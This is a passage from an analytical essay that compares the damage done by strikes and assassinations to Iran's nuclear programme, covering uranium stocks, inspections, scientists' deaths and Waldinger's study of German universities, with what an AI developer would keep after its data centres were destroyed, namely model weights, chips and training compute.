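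The day before the second war, the IAEA reported activity at several bombed sites, including Natanz and Fordow, but could not tell what the activity was for (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). Given Grossi's later statement, the agency evidently did not think it was repair work. People might have been clearing rubble, sealing entrances or retrieving equipment.

### The uranium that Iran had already enriched

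How soon Iran could make a bomb depends more on its enriched uranium than on any of the damaged buildings. Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. If Iran enriched all of it further, it would have enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick.

The material is valuable because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and centrifuges have to remove nearly all of the uranium-238. At 5 per cent enrichment, 19 atoms of uranium-238 are left for each atom of uranium-235. At 20 per cent, four are left, and at 60 per cent there are only two for every three atoms of uranium-235. The last step, to 90 per cent, removes most of those.

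The standard formula for the work of separating uranium gives a similar answer. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, enriching to 60 per cent takes about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Iran's 60 per cent uranium took thousands of centrifuges years to produce. Most of those centrifuges no longer exist, but so little work remains that a small plant could enrich the uranium the rest of the way to 90 per cent.

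Arguments about Iran often confuse its surviving uranium with surviving know-how. If Iran gave up its 60 per cent enriched uranium, its engineers would know as much as before but would have to start again from a lower level of enrichment. Even a less experienced team that still had the uranium would need only to build a small plant and run it for a short time. If Iran built a bomb quickly, that would therefore be weak evidence that know-how had survived the bombing, because much of the enrichment would have been done beforehand.

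Nobody outside Iran knows what condition the enriched uranium is in. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of it was intact, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Diplomats said much of it had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that seemed to have escaped destruction. Earlier that month the IAEA had seen vehicles going regularly to and from the entrance. The Institute for Science and International Security names three other places where enriched uranium might be buried: Fordow, a tunnel Iran built at Natanz in 2007, and Pickaxe Mountain.

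Some containers could have leaked or become unreachable under rubble. Iran would also have to turn the enriched gas into metal for a weapon, and its plant for doing that is gone. A laboratory could handle the small amount needed for one bomb, but setting up the laboratory would take time and the right specialists.

### Why nobody has seen repairs

Iran's letters to the IAEA suggest that it feared another attack. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and the second war began later that month. In November it told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. A government that fears another attack has little reason to put new centrifuges in a hall whose location its enemies already know.

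Fear of another attack could also explain why Iran responded differently to the earlier attacks. Rebuilding after the explosions of 2020 and 2021 risked more sabotage, while rebuilding after June 2025 risked another bombing campaign, which did come eight months later. But the letters give Iran's reason for keeping inspectors out, not its reason for leaving the buildings alone. The reason they give also suits Iran, and an Iranian official who wanted to hide work at another site would write the same thing.

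The loss of machines and factories must also slow rebuilding. Iran took more than four years to add about 16,000 centrifuges to its plants, even though its workshops were running and some old machines came out of storage. Replacing 22,000 would take years even without another attack. Iran's engineers probably also have far fewer spares in 2026 than the thousands they had when they replaced centrifuges after Stuxnet.

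A shortage of centrifuges can explain why the old plants are not enriching, but it doesn't fully explain why the IAEA has seen no construction. Iran doesn't need centrifuges to clear a tunnel, pour concrete or restore an electricity supply, and it could have started those jobs while the workshops made new machines. If it had been short only of machines, it would probably have done some repairs to the halls by the autumn of 2026. But it may have seen no point in hurrying to finish a hall that would stand empty.

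Iran's leaders may have decided not to rebuild yet, perhaps to save money or to keep the question open as something to trade for sanctions relief. They have not publicly given up the programme. In December 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's own technical expertise would make it possible to rebuild the damaged installations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Eighteen months after the first strikes, he was still speaking of rebuilding as something in the future.

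It is hard to tell whether Iran's leaders left the sites in ruins out of fear or as a political choice, because the threat of bombing is one of the things they would weigh in making that choice. If the threat went away and Iran started to rebuild, fear had probably been holding it back. If it still did not rebuild, its leaders must have had other reasons. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. This might have provided such a test, but by Iran's account the American threats continued, so the test never took place.

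Fading skill is the least likely reason. Iran's engineers had been building and running centrifuges up to the day of the first strikes, and North Korea's operators restarted a reactor after much longer breaks. The scientists' deaths may have left a gap in weapons work, but repairing an enrichment hall does not require warhead designers.

### Work that inspectors cannot see

Iran may also be rebuilding somewhere else, and two sites attract the most suspicion.

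Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the plant was attacked. The IAEA can't confirm that, and doesn't know whether the plant contains any uranium or ever operated.

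The other is Pickaxe Mountain. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that satellite images showed more construction there since the June strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls it a possible site for a rebuilt centrifuge programme, from making parts to enriching uranium. The work fits what Iran said in 2020 about moving centrifuge assembly underground, so Iran may only be finishing that project. Satellite images can show trucks and fresh concrete at the tunnel entrances, but not whether there are centrifuges inside.

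The activity at Pickaxe Mountain is the best public evidence that Iran has not stopped rebuilding altogether. It also fits a fear of air strikes better than a purely political decision to wait, since a government that feared strikes would dig. But tunnelling is not a nuclear skill, so even a large new complex would not prove that Iran can still make centrifuges at its old pace.

The rules that should give early warning of a new plant no longer work in Iran. Under the version that the IAEA applies elsewhere, a country must hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped following that version in February 2021. The older version requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive, so Iran could build most of a plant in secret and claim to be within its obligations, though the IAEA rejects that reading.

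Inspectors have less access now than they had before the second war. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran let them into 12 of the 13 facilities that the June strikes had spared, but none of the bombed ones. Since the war they have visited only Bushehr. Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying in June 2026 that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen". They had not happened by late November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Eslami said in December that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks.

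Some of Iran's reasons for refusing inspections are plausible. It objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody misused what inspectors learned. An exact account of which tunnels survived would help anyone planning another raid. It would also show whether Iran had moved its uranium. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi has rejected inspectors' safety as an excuse, pointing out that the agency works in wartime Ukraine. The four Western governments, citing Grossi, say that nothing technical prevents a visit.

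### What an inspection could settle

Inspectors would probably start with the uranium at Isfahan. They could count and weigh the containers, measure the enrichment of their contents, and compare the results with the records from June 2025. If all 440.9 kilograms were there at 60 per cent, Iran could not have turned any of it into material for a bomb. If some was missing, inspectors would have to find out whether Iran had moved it or lost it in the bombing. The IAEA's guidelines call for such a check every month, but Grossi acknowledged to the board in June 2026 that the agency had lost its continuous record of the material (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors might therefore need months to reconstruct what had happened to it.

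At Pickaxe Mountain and the undeclared location of the Isfahan plant, inspectors could look for the pipes, cooling and power supplies that cascades need. They could also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for uranium particles, which would show whether anyone had handled enriched uranium there and how highly enriched it was. A finished hall with working cascades would show that Grossi's forecast had erred only in being too cautious about where to look. Empty tunnels would make hidden enrichment less likely, although inspectors could never search every workshop in Iran.

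A count of centrifuge parts would help show whether Iran paused out of fear or because it lacked machines. A shortage could not explain the pause if Iran had several thousand finished rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge, in storage and had installed none of them. If its stores were nearly empty and its workshops wrecked, a shortage could explain much of the pause. Inspectors could use production records since 2021 to check whether the count was complete.

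To measure know-how, inspectors would need more than a complete inventory. They would need to know how many centrifuges the workshops had made since the strikes, how many had failed their tests, and how those figures compared with those from before June 2025. A similar failure rate with the same staff would mean the skill had lasted. A much higher rate might mean Iran had lost people it could not easily replace, but worse materials or improvised tools could also explain it, so inspectors would have to question the engineers who had done the work.

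## Killing scientists and destroying records

An attacker who wants to take away a state's know-how has to target its engineers and the records that could teach their successors. Israel has targeted both in Iran, and nobody outside Iran knows how much this has slowed the programme. Researchers have better measurements for German and Austrian universities, which lost scientists in the 1930s and buildings in the 1940s. Losing scientists harmed the universities for much longer than losing buildings did.

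### The killings

Five people connected with Iran's nuclear work died between 2007 and 2012 in confirmed or suspected assassinations. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey 2012) describes the first four. Ardeshir Hassanpour, a physicist at the uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, died of gas poisoning in 2007, possibly by accident. In 2010 bombs killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor, and Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer. Another bomb wounded Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Gunmen shot dead Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in 2011. The fifth, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, worked at the Natanz enrichment plant and died in January 2012 when a magnetic bomb blew up his car.

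In November 2020 a satellite-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons work for two decades. According to Al Majalla, agents had smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces.

Israel did not admit to the early killings, but it immediately announced those of June 2025. By Al Majalla's account, it had chosen ten senior scientists the previous November and tracked their addresses and habits. On the first night of the war it killed nine at the same time, at home in their beds, so that none could warn the others. The tenth died hours later. Most counts put the number of scientists killed at 14 or more. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19, but they include a specialist in artificial intelligence who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

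During the second war, on 28 February 2026, the Israeli military said it had killed Hossein Jabal Amelian and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, the current and former heads of Iran's weapons-research organisation, known by its Persian initials, SPND (IDF, 2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later claimed that strikes had killed two more nuclear scientists, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

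### What the dead scientists knew

Nearly all the scientists on Israel's 2025 list worked on weaponisation. The Institute studied the careers of the eleven people the Israeli military named. All had links to SPND, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, the bomb project that Iran wound down in 2003. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, which is how an implosion bomb squeezes its core. Four knew about neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction at the right instant, and four knew about the instruments used to test bomb components. At least three could write or run computer simulations of a nuclear explosion. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical.

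These deaths could matter a great deal for a warhead, because very few Iranians worked in some of the specialities. FDD's *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025) describes three of the dead as among the few Iranians who could calculate the yield of a bomb. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, relied partly on unnamed Western officials for its profiles, so outsiders can't check how many Iranians had this skill.

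An attacker also has to guess whose skills the programme will need next. Tobey, a former American non-proliferation official, points out that a scientist's past achievements are a poor guide to this. As a programme matures, engineers may become more valuable than physicists, and the technicians who operate the machines may be the hardest to do without. The eleven men on the Israeli list were 60 years old on average and had done their best-documented bomb work more than twenty years earlier. They may have been the only people who understood the whole design, or they may have been managers whose younger staff had long since taken over the practical work.

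American intelligence faced the same problem in 1944, when it sent the agent Moe Berg to a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg had a pistol and orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg left him alone. Several scientists at Los Alamos had studied with Heisenberg, yet they had greatly overestimated his part in the German project. Hans Bethe, who had helped propose kidnapping him in 1942, said later that by 1944 the idea "made no sense" because little was going on in Germany.

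### The archive, the headquarters and the universities

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 110,000 documents from the archive of Iran's weapons programme. The theft exposed the programme's secrets, but Iran probably lost little knowledge. Seven years later Israel bombed SPND's headquarters, where, according to the Institute, the basement held another copy of the archive. If that is right, Iran could have kept using the documents in the years between. It may have further copies, since a digital one would fit in a pocket.

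The stolen documents were more useful to Israel. They show who attended which meetings and who ran which project, and they include photographs of the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in June 2025, at explosives tests. Thorough records help a state withstand the loss of its experts, but anyone who steals the records can use them to identify those experts.

Israel also attacked places where Iran could train replacements. Ten of the eleven scientists had held university posts, five of them as professors at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. In June 2025 Israel bombed Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, and some sources reported strikes on Shahid Beheshti as well, according to Times Higher Education's *Israel's strikes have sent shockwaves through Iran's academic community*.

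The attacks on universities went much further in 2026. A missile destroyed Shahid Beheshti's laser and plasma laboratory on 3 April, and three days later a bomb hit Sharif University of Technology, often called Iran's MIT (Ramezani, *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, 2026). SciDev.Net's *Iran war hits 'centres of hope', halts science research* (2026) reported that local authorities had counted more than 30 damaged universities by May, and that there were fears young scientists would leave the country. If they do, Iran will have fewer people to recruit in ten years' time, but the senior staff who would build a bomb in the next year or two have already graduated.

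### Iran's efforts to protect and replace its experts

The Institute says the killings removed the "most capable and experienced personnel" in Iran's weapons programme, along with managers who would be hard to replace. It concedes that Iran coped with the six deaths before 2025, but expects recovery to take far longer this time because Israel killed so many people at once and threatened anyone who might succeed them.

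Iranian officials reply that the dead scientists have plenty of successors, and one said that hundreds could replace them. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had "created a gap" that would take time to fill. In December 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of the atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster Vesti that the dead professors' students were outstanding engineers who were now working for the country (Kondratyeva, 2026, in *Iran's nuclear industry cannot be destroyed by military strikes*).

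Eslami's argument has some merit, since both Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi had supervised many theses. But the theses covered open subjects such as neutron physics and lasers, and a student could learn a lot of relevant science from them without seeing how the parts of a warhead fit together. The Institute believes the open research gave the secret programme a pool of recruits, who would have learned the rest inside it. If so, the students are a good source of beginners, and how fast they can progress depends on how many experienced people are still alive to teach them.

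Iran has tried to protect its surviving scientists by moving them and their families to guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast. Universities replaced the ones who had been teaching. Hiding may save the scientists' lives, but it gives them fewer chances to work beside younger colleagues and pass on tacit knowledge. The threat of assassination could therefore slow the training of successors even if Israel never killed anyone else.

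Israel justified its 2025 attack by saying that Iran's weapons work had "accelerated significantly" in the preceding months, which suggests that the earlier killings had not stopped it. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute also mentions signs that Iran had revived long-dormant weapons research by mid-2024. Israel had an interest in making the threat look urgent, but if its account is right, Iran still had enough experts for the work after losing Fakhrizadeh and several colleagues.

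Killings can also provoke a government into speeding up its nuclear programme. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, notes that soon after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and use more advanced centrifuges, and to cut back inspections if sanctions relief did not come. Iran had been exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal since 2019, so it might have taken these steps anyway, but the killing helped those who wanted to take them quickly.

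The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an enemy from getting weapons of mass destruction. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they conclude that targeting scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end one. States have tended to target scientists alongside sabotage, sanctions and bombing, and in programmes that were already in trouble, so it is hard to tell what caused any delay.

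### What German universities lost

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) compares the separate effects that losing scientists and losing buildings had on university research. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities in 1933 and extended the purge to Austria in 1938. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed buildings at many of the same universities.

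He listed all the professors and lecturers in physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities (105 departments) at seven dates from 1926 to 1980. He measured each department's output by its staff's papers in leading journals, and checked the results against how often other scientists cited those papers. To measure the bomb damage, he and his assistants went through university archives, where departments had filed reports on their ruined buildings to get money for repairs.

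The comparison works because the losses from the purge and the bombing both fell unevenly, for reasons that had little to do with how a department was likely to develop. The purge removed about 15 per cent of physicists, 14 per cent of chemists and 19 per cent of mathematicians, but some departments lost more than 60 per cent of their staff and others lost nobody. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but no physicists. For much of the war, bomber crews could barely hit a chosen town, so they could not target individual departments.

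Leaving out the controls he added later, Waldinger's model is:

output of department d in year t = d's usual level + the general change in year t + a(t) × scientists d lost + b(t) × share of buildings d lost

The first two terms allow for some departments always being better than others and for all of them changing over time. He wanted to find a(t) and b(t). If a(t) is still negative in 1980, departments that lost scientists in the 1930s were still publishing less than one would expect from their earlier record.

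The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so losing 10 per cent of staff meant losing one person. Waldinger gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments differed in output. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a middle-ranked department to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would move it only to about the 48th.

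| | After losing 10% of its scientists | After losing 10% of its buildings |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement after the loss | Output down by about 0.2 (1940) | Output down by about 0.05 (1950) |
| 1961 | Still down | Recovered |
| 1980 | Still down | No lasting loss |

By 1970 the bombed departments were, if anything, doing slightly better than the others, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities.

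The contrast is a little less sharp than these figures suggest. An earlier version of the article, Waldinger (2012), allowed for errors in the damage reports and found a larger effect of bombing, 0.13 in 1950 and still 0.11 in 1961. On that estimate, losing buildings was at first more than half as harmful as losing people, and recovery took until 1970, but losing people was still more harmful in the long run.

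The loss of leading scientists did the most harm. Eleven of the dismissed scientists had won Nobel Prizes or would later win them. Losing someone from the top 5 per cent lowered a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, several times the effect of losing an average colleague. The department lost that person's papers and also had more trouble attracting good successors, and the weaker scientists it hired attracted weaker recruits in turn. This fall in the quality of recruits is Waldinger's main explanation for why a purge in the 1930s still reduced output in 1980.

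### Colleagues of scientists who died

A purge also frightens the scientists who stay, so deaths from natural causes come closer to showing the effect of the loss itself. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career, and compared their co-authors' later work with that of similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they lost a source of ideas more than practical help.

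A decline of 5 to 8 per cent would not stop a weapons programme. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later found, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders moved in and filled the gap by publishing more, often with new ideas. A secret bomb project can't count on outsiders to volunteer, so it has to find and vet replacements and persuade them to take a job that may have got their predecessor killed.

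### How far this applies to a nuclear programme

Waldinger's results fit warhead design better than enrichment. A university department competes to discover new things, and one brilliant person can make a big difference to that. An enrichment plant has to repeat a known process thousands of times, so it needs many competent people more than a few brilliant ones. A bomb design group is more like a university department, because it depends on the judgement of a few senior people.

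Even so, a state that wants a bomb needs only a design group good enough to reach a fixed goal once, not the best in the world. A team can fall a long way in a ranking and still build a crude weapon, perhaps a year or two later than it otherwise would have. Waldinger's measure of output can't be converted into months of delay.

The buildings in his study are also not very comparable to a centrifuge hall. The estimated effect of bombing was about the same in mathematics as in chemistry, although mathematicians hardly need laboratories. The estimates for single subjects are imprecise, but they suggest that the study mostly measured the general disruption of losing offices and libraries. Engineers cannot work around the loss of a centrifuge hall the way a physicist can write a paper in a borrowed room, because they need centrifuges to enrich uranium. The German universities were also not bombed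 again after 1945, so they had a long period to recover that a nuclear programme under threat may never get.

Another difficulty is that Waldinger compares departments with each other. If a gifted young chemist avoided a purged department and joined an undamaged one, the gap between the two would widen, but German chemistry as a whole would lose nothing. A government running a single weapons programme cares about the national total, and it can order people to go where it needs them.

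Israel also killed a much smaller share of Iran's nuclear workforce than the Nazi purge removed from German science, perhaps 20 people out of hundreds or thousands. The share may have been much larger within specialities such as yield calculation. The German results therefore suggest that the killings could hold back Iran's weapon design for a long time if the dead included most of the leading people in a speciality and fear keeps good recruits away. The results give no reason to think the killings would hold back enrichment.

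### Paying scientists or letting them leave

Governments have also tried to keep know-how out of use without harming the people who have it. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced unemployment or unpaid wages, and American officials feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The American Nunn–Lugar programme paid for securing and dismantling weapons, and related programmes found civilian research for the people who had built them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, gave such scientists grants for peaceful work. According to Agahi, the aim was to give them another place to use what they knew.

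It is hard to show whether this worked, because nobody knows how many scientists would otherwise have left. The best evidence is a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005 as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to. People may not do what they tell an interviewer, and the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects at home. Still, the grants could be useful without keeping everyone at home, because a proliferating state might need only a few scientists.

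Foreign funding for weapons scientists to do civilian research depends on their government's consent. Russia allowed foreigners to pay its scientists because it wanted the money and did not want them to go to work in North Korea. Iran's leaders want to keep their nuclear experts available, and would see a foreign grant to one of them as an attempt to recruit that person. Civilian research also keeps skills in practice, as it did for some of Iraq's chemists in the 1990s, so the state could put its experts back on weapons work if it changed its mind.

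Emigration takes the know-how out of the country. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists abroad for interviews, along with their families. Senator Joseph Biden proposed that the United States also offer permanent residence to Iraqi weapons scientists who told what they knew. The plan would have removed experts from Saddam Hussein's reach and helped establish whether he still had a weapons programme. But his government could punish any relatives who stayed behind, which made even willing scientists cautious. The inspectors had not interviewed anyone abroad by the time the war began in March 2003.

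Scientists who emigrate can still be questioned, unlike those who are killed. In Iraq, being able to question them would have been more useful than any delay, because there was no programme left to delay. Interviews abroad might have helped to correct the mistaken American estimate before the invasion.

### Legal and moral objections

The usual legal objection to killing nuclear scientists is that most of them are civilians. In wartime, an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and designing a weapon generally does not count. Most of the legal experts consulted for the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on this rule thought that it protected weapons scientists. Some doubted that it would hold for someone whose knowledge could decide a war, and gave the nuclear scientists of the Second World War as their example. Members of the armed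 forces don't have this protection, and FDD says at least one of the scientists killed in June 2025 was a member.

The objection to killing scientists is stronger outside a war. Tobey writes that nuclear scientists, unlike terrorists, pose no immediate threat of violence and are presumably obeying their own country's laws. He argues that the world would be more dangerous and less just if every state felt free to kill foreigners who improved an enemy's weapons. Israel's method in 2025 raises a further problem, because bombing scientists in their homes also killed many of their family members.

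Universities have similar protection. A legal expert quoted by the American television station KQ2 said that storing weapons in a university building could make it a lawful target, but that teaching or research alone generally would not. Israel said that the sites it hit at some universities were military and that Imam Hossein University had been used to develop weapons.

Defenders of the killings argue that they are self-defence. A state that expects a nuclear attack can't wait until the bomb exists, they say, and killing a few of the people building it may kill fewer people than a war or a nuclear strike would. Tobey accepts that governments that fear annihilation will reason this way. He thinks a prudent government would do so only if it had solid evidence of a covert weapons programme, the enemy running the programme threatened its existence, and diplomacy had no credible chance of success.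 Israel's critics can dispute that at least two of these conditions were met in June 2025, because American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was actively pursuing a bomb and Iran was in talks with the United States.

The argument about saving lives also weakens if the killings accompany a war instead of replacing one. Tobey thought in 2012 that secret killings might provoke less retaliation than air strikes, because the attacker could deny them. In 2025 and 2026 Israel killed the scientists openly, during large bombing campaigns.

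He also warned that such killings would make inspections harder. Inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear programme, and a government can refuse to tell them, arguing that the names might reach an assassin. Abbasi-Davani made much the same accusation in 2011, when he urged the IAEA to "clear its name" over the killings of his colleagues. Killing scientists may therefore leave an attacker knowing less about the programme.

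### How to tell whether the deaths caused a delay

Investigators could test whether the killings delayed Iran's programme by applying Waldinger's method to it. They would list the tasks a warhead requires, identify those that had lost their leading experts, and compare progress on them with progress on the other tasks, before and after June 2025. Suppose work on neutron initiators, which lost four specialists, stalled while work on shaping uranium metal continued at its old pace. That would be good evidence that the deaths caused the delay, since sanctions, bombing and a change of orders would probably have slowed both.

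Investigators would still have to allow for damaged equipment, because Israel bombed laboratories as well as homes. They could check whether the new staff were repeating experiments that the Amad Plan had finished by 2003. Some repetition would be normal, since the Soviet designers repeated American experiments even though they had a full description of the bomb. If the new staff had the old reports and still failed at tests that had worked twenty years earlier, they had probably lost tacit knowledge when their predecessors died. If they failed because they could not find the reports, the bombing of the archive had set the programme back more than the killings had.

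## What survives when AI data centres are destroyed

An air strike on an AI developer's data centres would destroy its chips, but most of its researchers work elsewhere, and it can store its finished models elsewhere too. The developer would then be in much the same position as Iran's nuclear organisation after June 2025, with most of its know-how and little of its machinery. The main difference is that far more of an AI developer's know-how is explicit. The most valuable part is the model file, which can be used again as soon as someone finds chips to run it on.

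### What a developer has

A developer's physical assets are its chips, the network that joins them, and buildings with a very large supply of electricity and cooling. It also has model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model), training data, the code for training and running models, and records of past experiments. Its staff know which methods worked, which failed, and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

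A strike on the data centres destroys the physical assets and any weights, data or code stored nowhere else. Few researchers would die, because they have little reason to be in the buildings. Their tacit skills would probably hold up better than those of engineers from a bombed enrichment plant, because AI researchers can keep practising on borrowed or rented chips.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

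In March 2026, at the start of its second war with the United States and Israel, Iran launched drones at data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that drones hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another struck close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

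AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the UAE.

AWS said that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and for Bahrain it promised only another update in early 2027. Amazon could afford the repairs, as it planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, but it may have been reluctant to install expensive machines within range of more drones. According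 to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE was considering putting data centres underground, as Iran has done with its centrifuges.

These were general cloud sites, and as far as is publicly known, nobody was training large AI models in them. The attacks still show that a developer needs distant copies of its weights, because a copy in the next zone can be lost in the same campaign. They are a less reliable guide to how fast an AI developer could resume work. Amazon's customers could move because other regions had room for them. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. A developer that suddenly needed several hundred thousand AI chips might not find anyone willing to rent them out.

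### Why weights keep their value for only a while

A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and the file is not very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Wen Zhou (2026) reports in *Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro opens its weights* that they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. The compressed version would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

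A model's weights resemble Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium in that most of the work is already done. Thousands of chips ran for months to produce the weights, which would survive even if all those chips were destroyed. A developer can also keep copies of its weights in ten countries, whereas Iran has only one stock of its uranium.

Weights don't fade the way unused skill might, but they lose value as other developers release better models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) shows how quickly by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December, 29 days later, the same weights were 93 days behind.

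Other open-weight models have had similar gaps. Several of the best-known ones were two to six months behind when they came out, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different capability index, Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months in the first part of 2026. The real gaps are probably longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

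These gaps limit what an attacker can take away. A developer that lost every copy of its own weights could download a model about as good as the best publicly available model from three months earlier. It would still lose its unreleased work and whatever made its own models distinctive. A nuclear programme has no such fallback because enriched uranium is not freely available.

### Running a model and training one

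Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for counting AI chips, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 18 of them to hold the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a few dozen is more realistic, which is too many for a home but manageable for a medium-sized company.

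Training needs thousands of chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision often used in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months.

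Kaplan was referring to most models, and Anthropic's largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Even so, the chips for one such training run are a tiny part of the world's supply. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

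The total has grown a lot since then. In July Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that they are equivalent to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute (the processing power of AI chips). That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, though the unfinished sites make this figure rough. If an attacker somehow destroyed all of these sites, nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute would be left. A single developer could still lose most of its own, because it may keep its chips in a few big buildings.

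Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and loses seven-eighths of them. The remaining 125,000 could carry out three or four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each or run several thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not both. The developer would also want chips for experiments. It would have to turn customers away to keep training, which would leave it less income to pay for new chips.

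### How much progress comes from better methods

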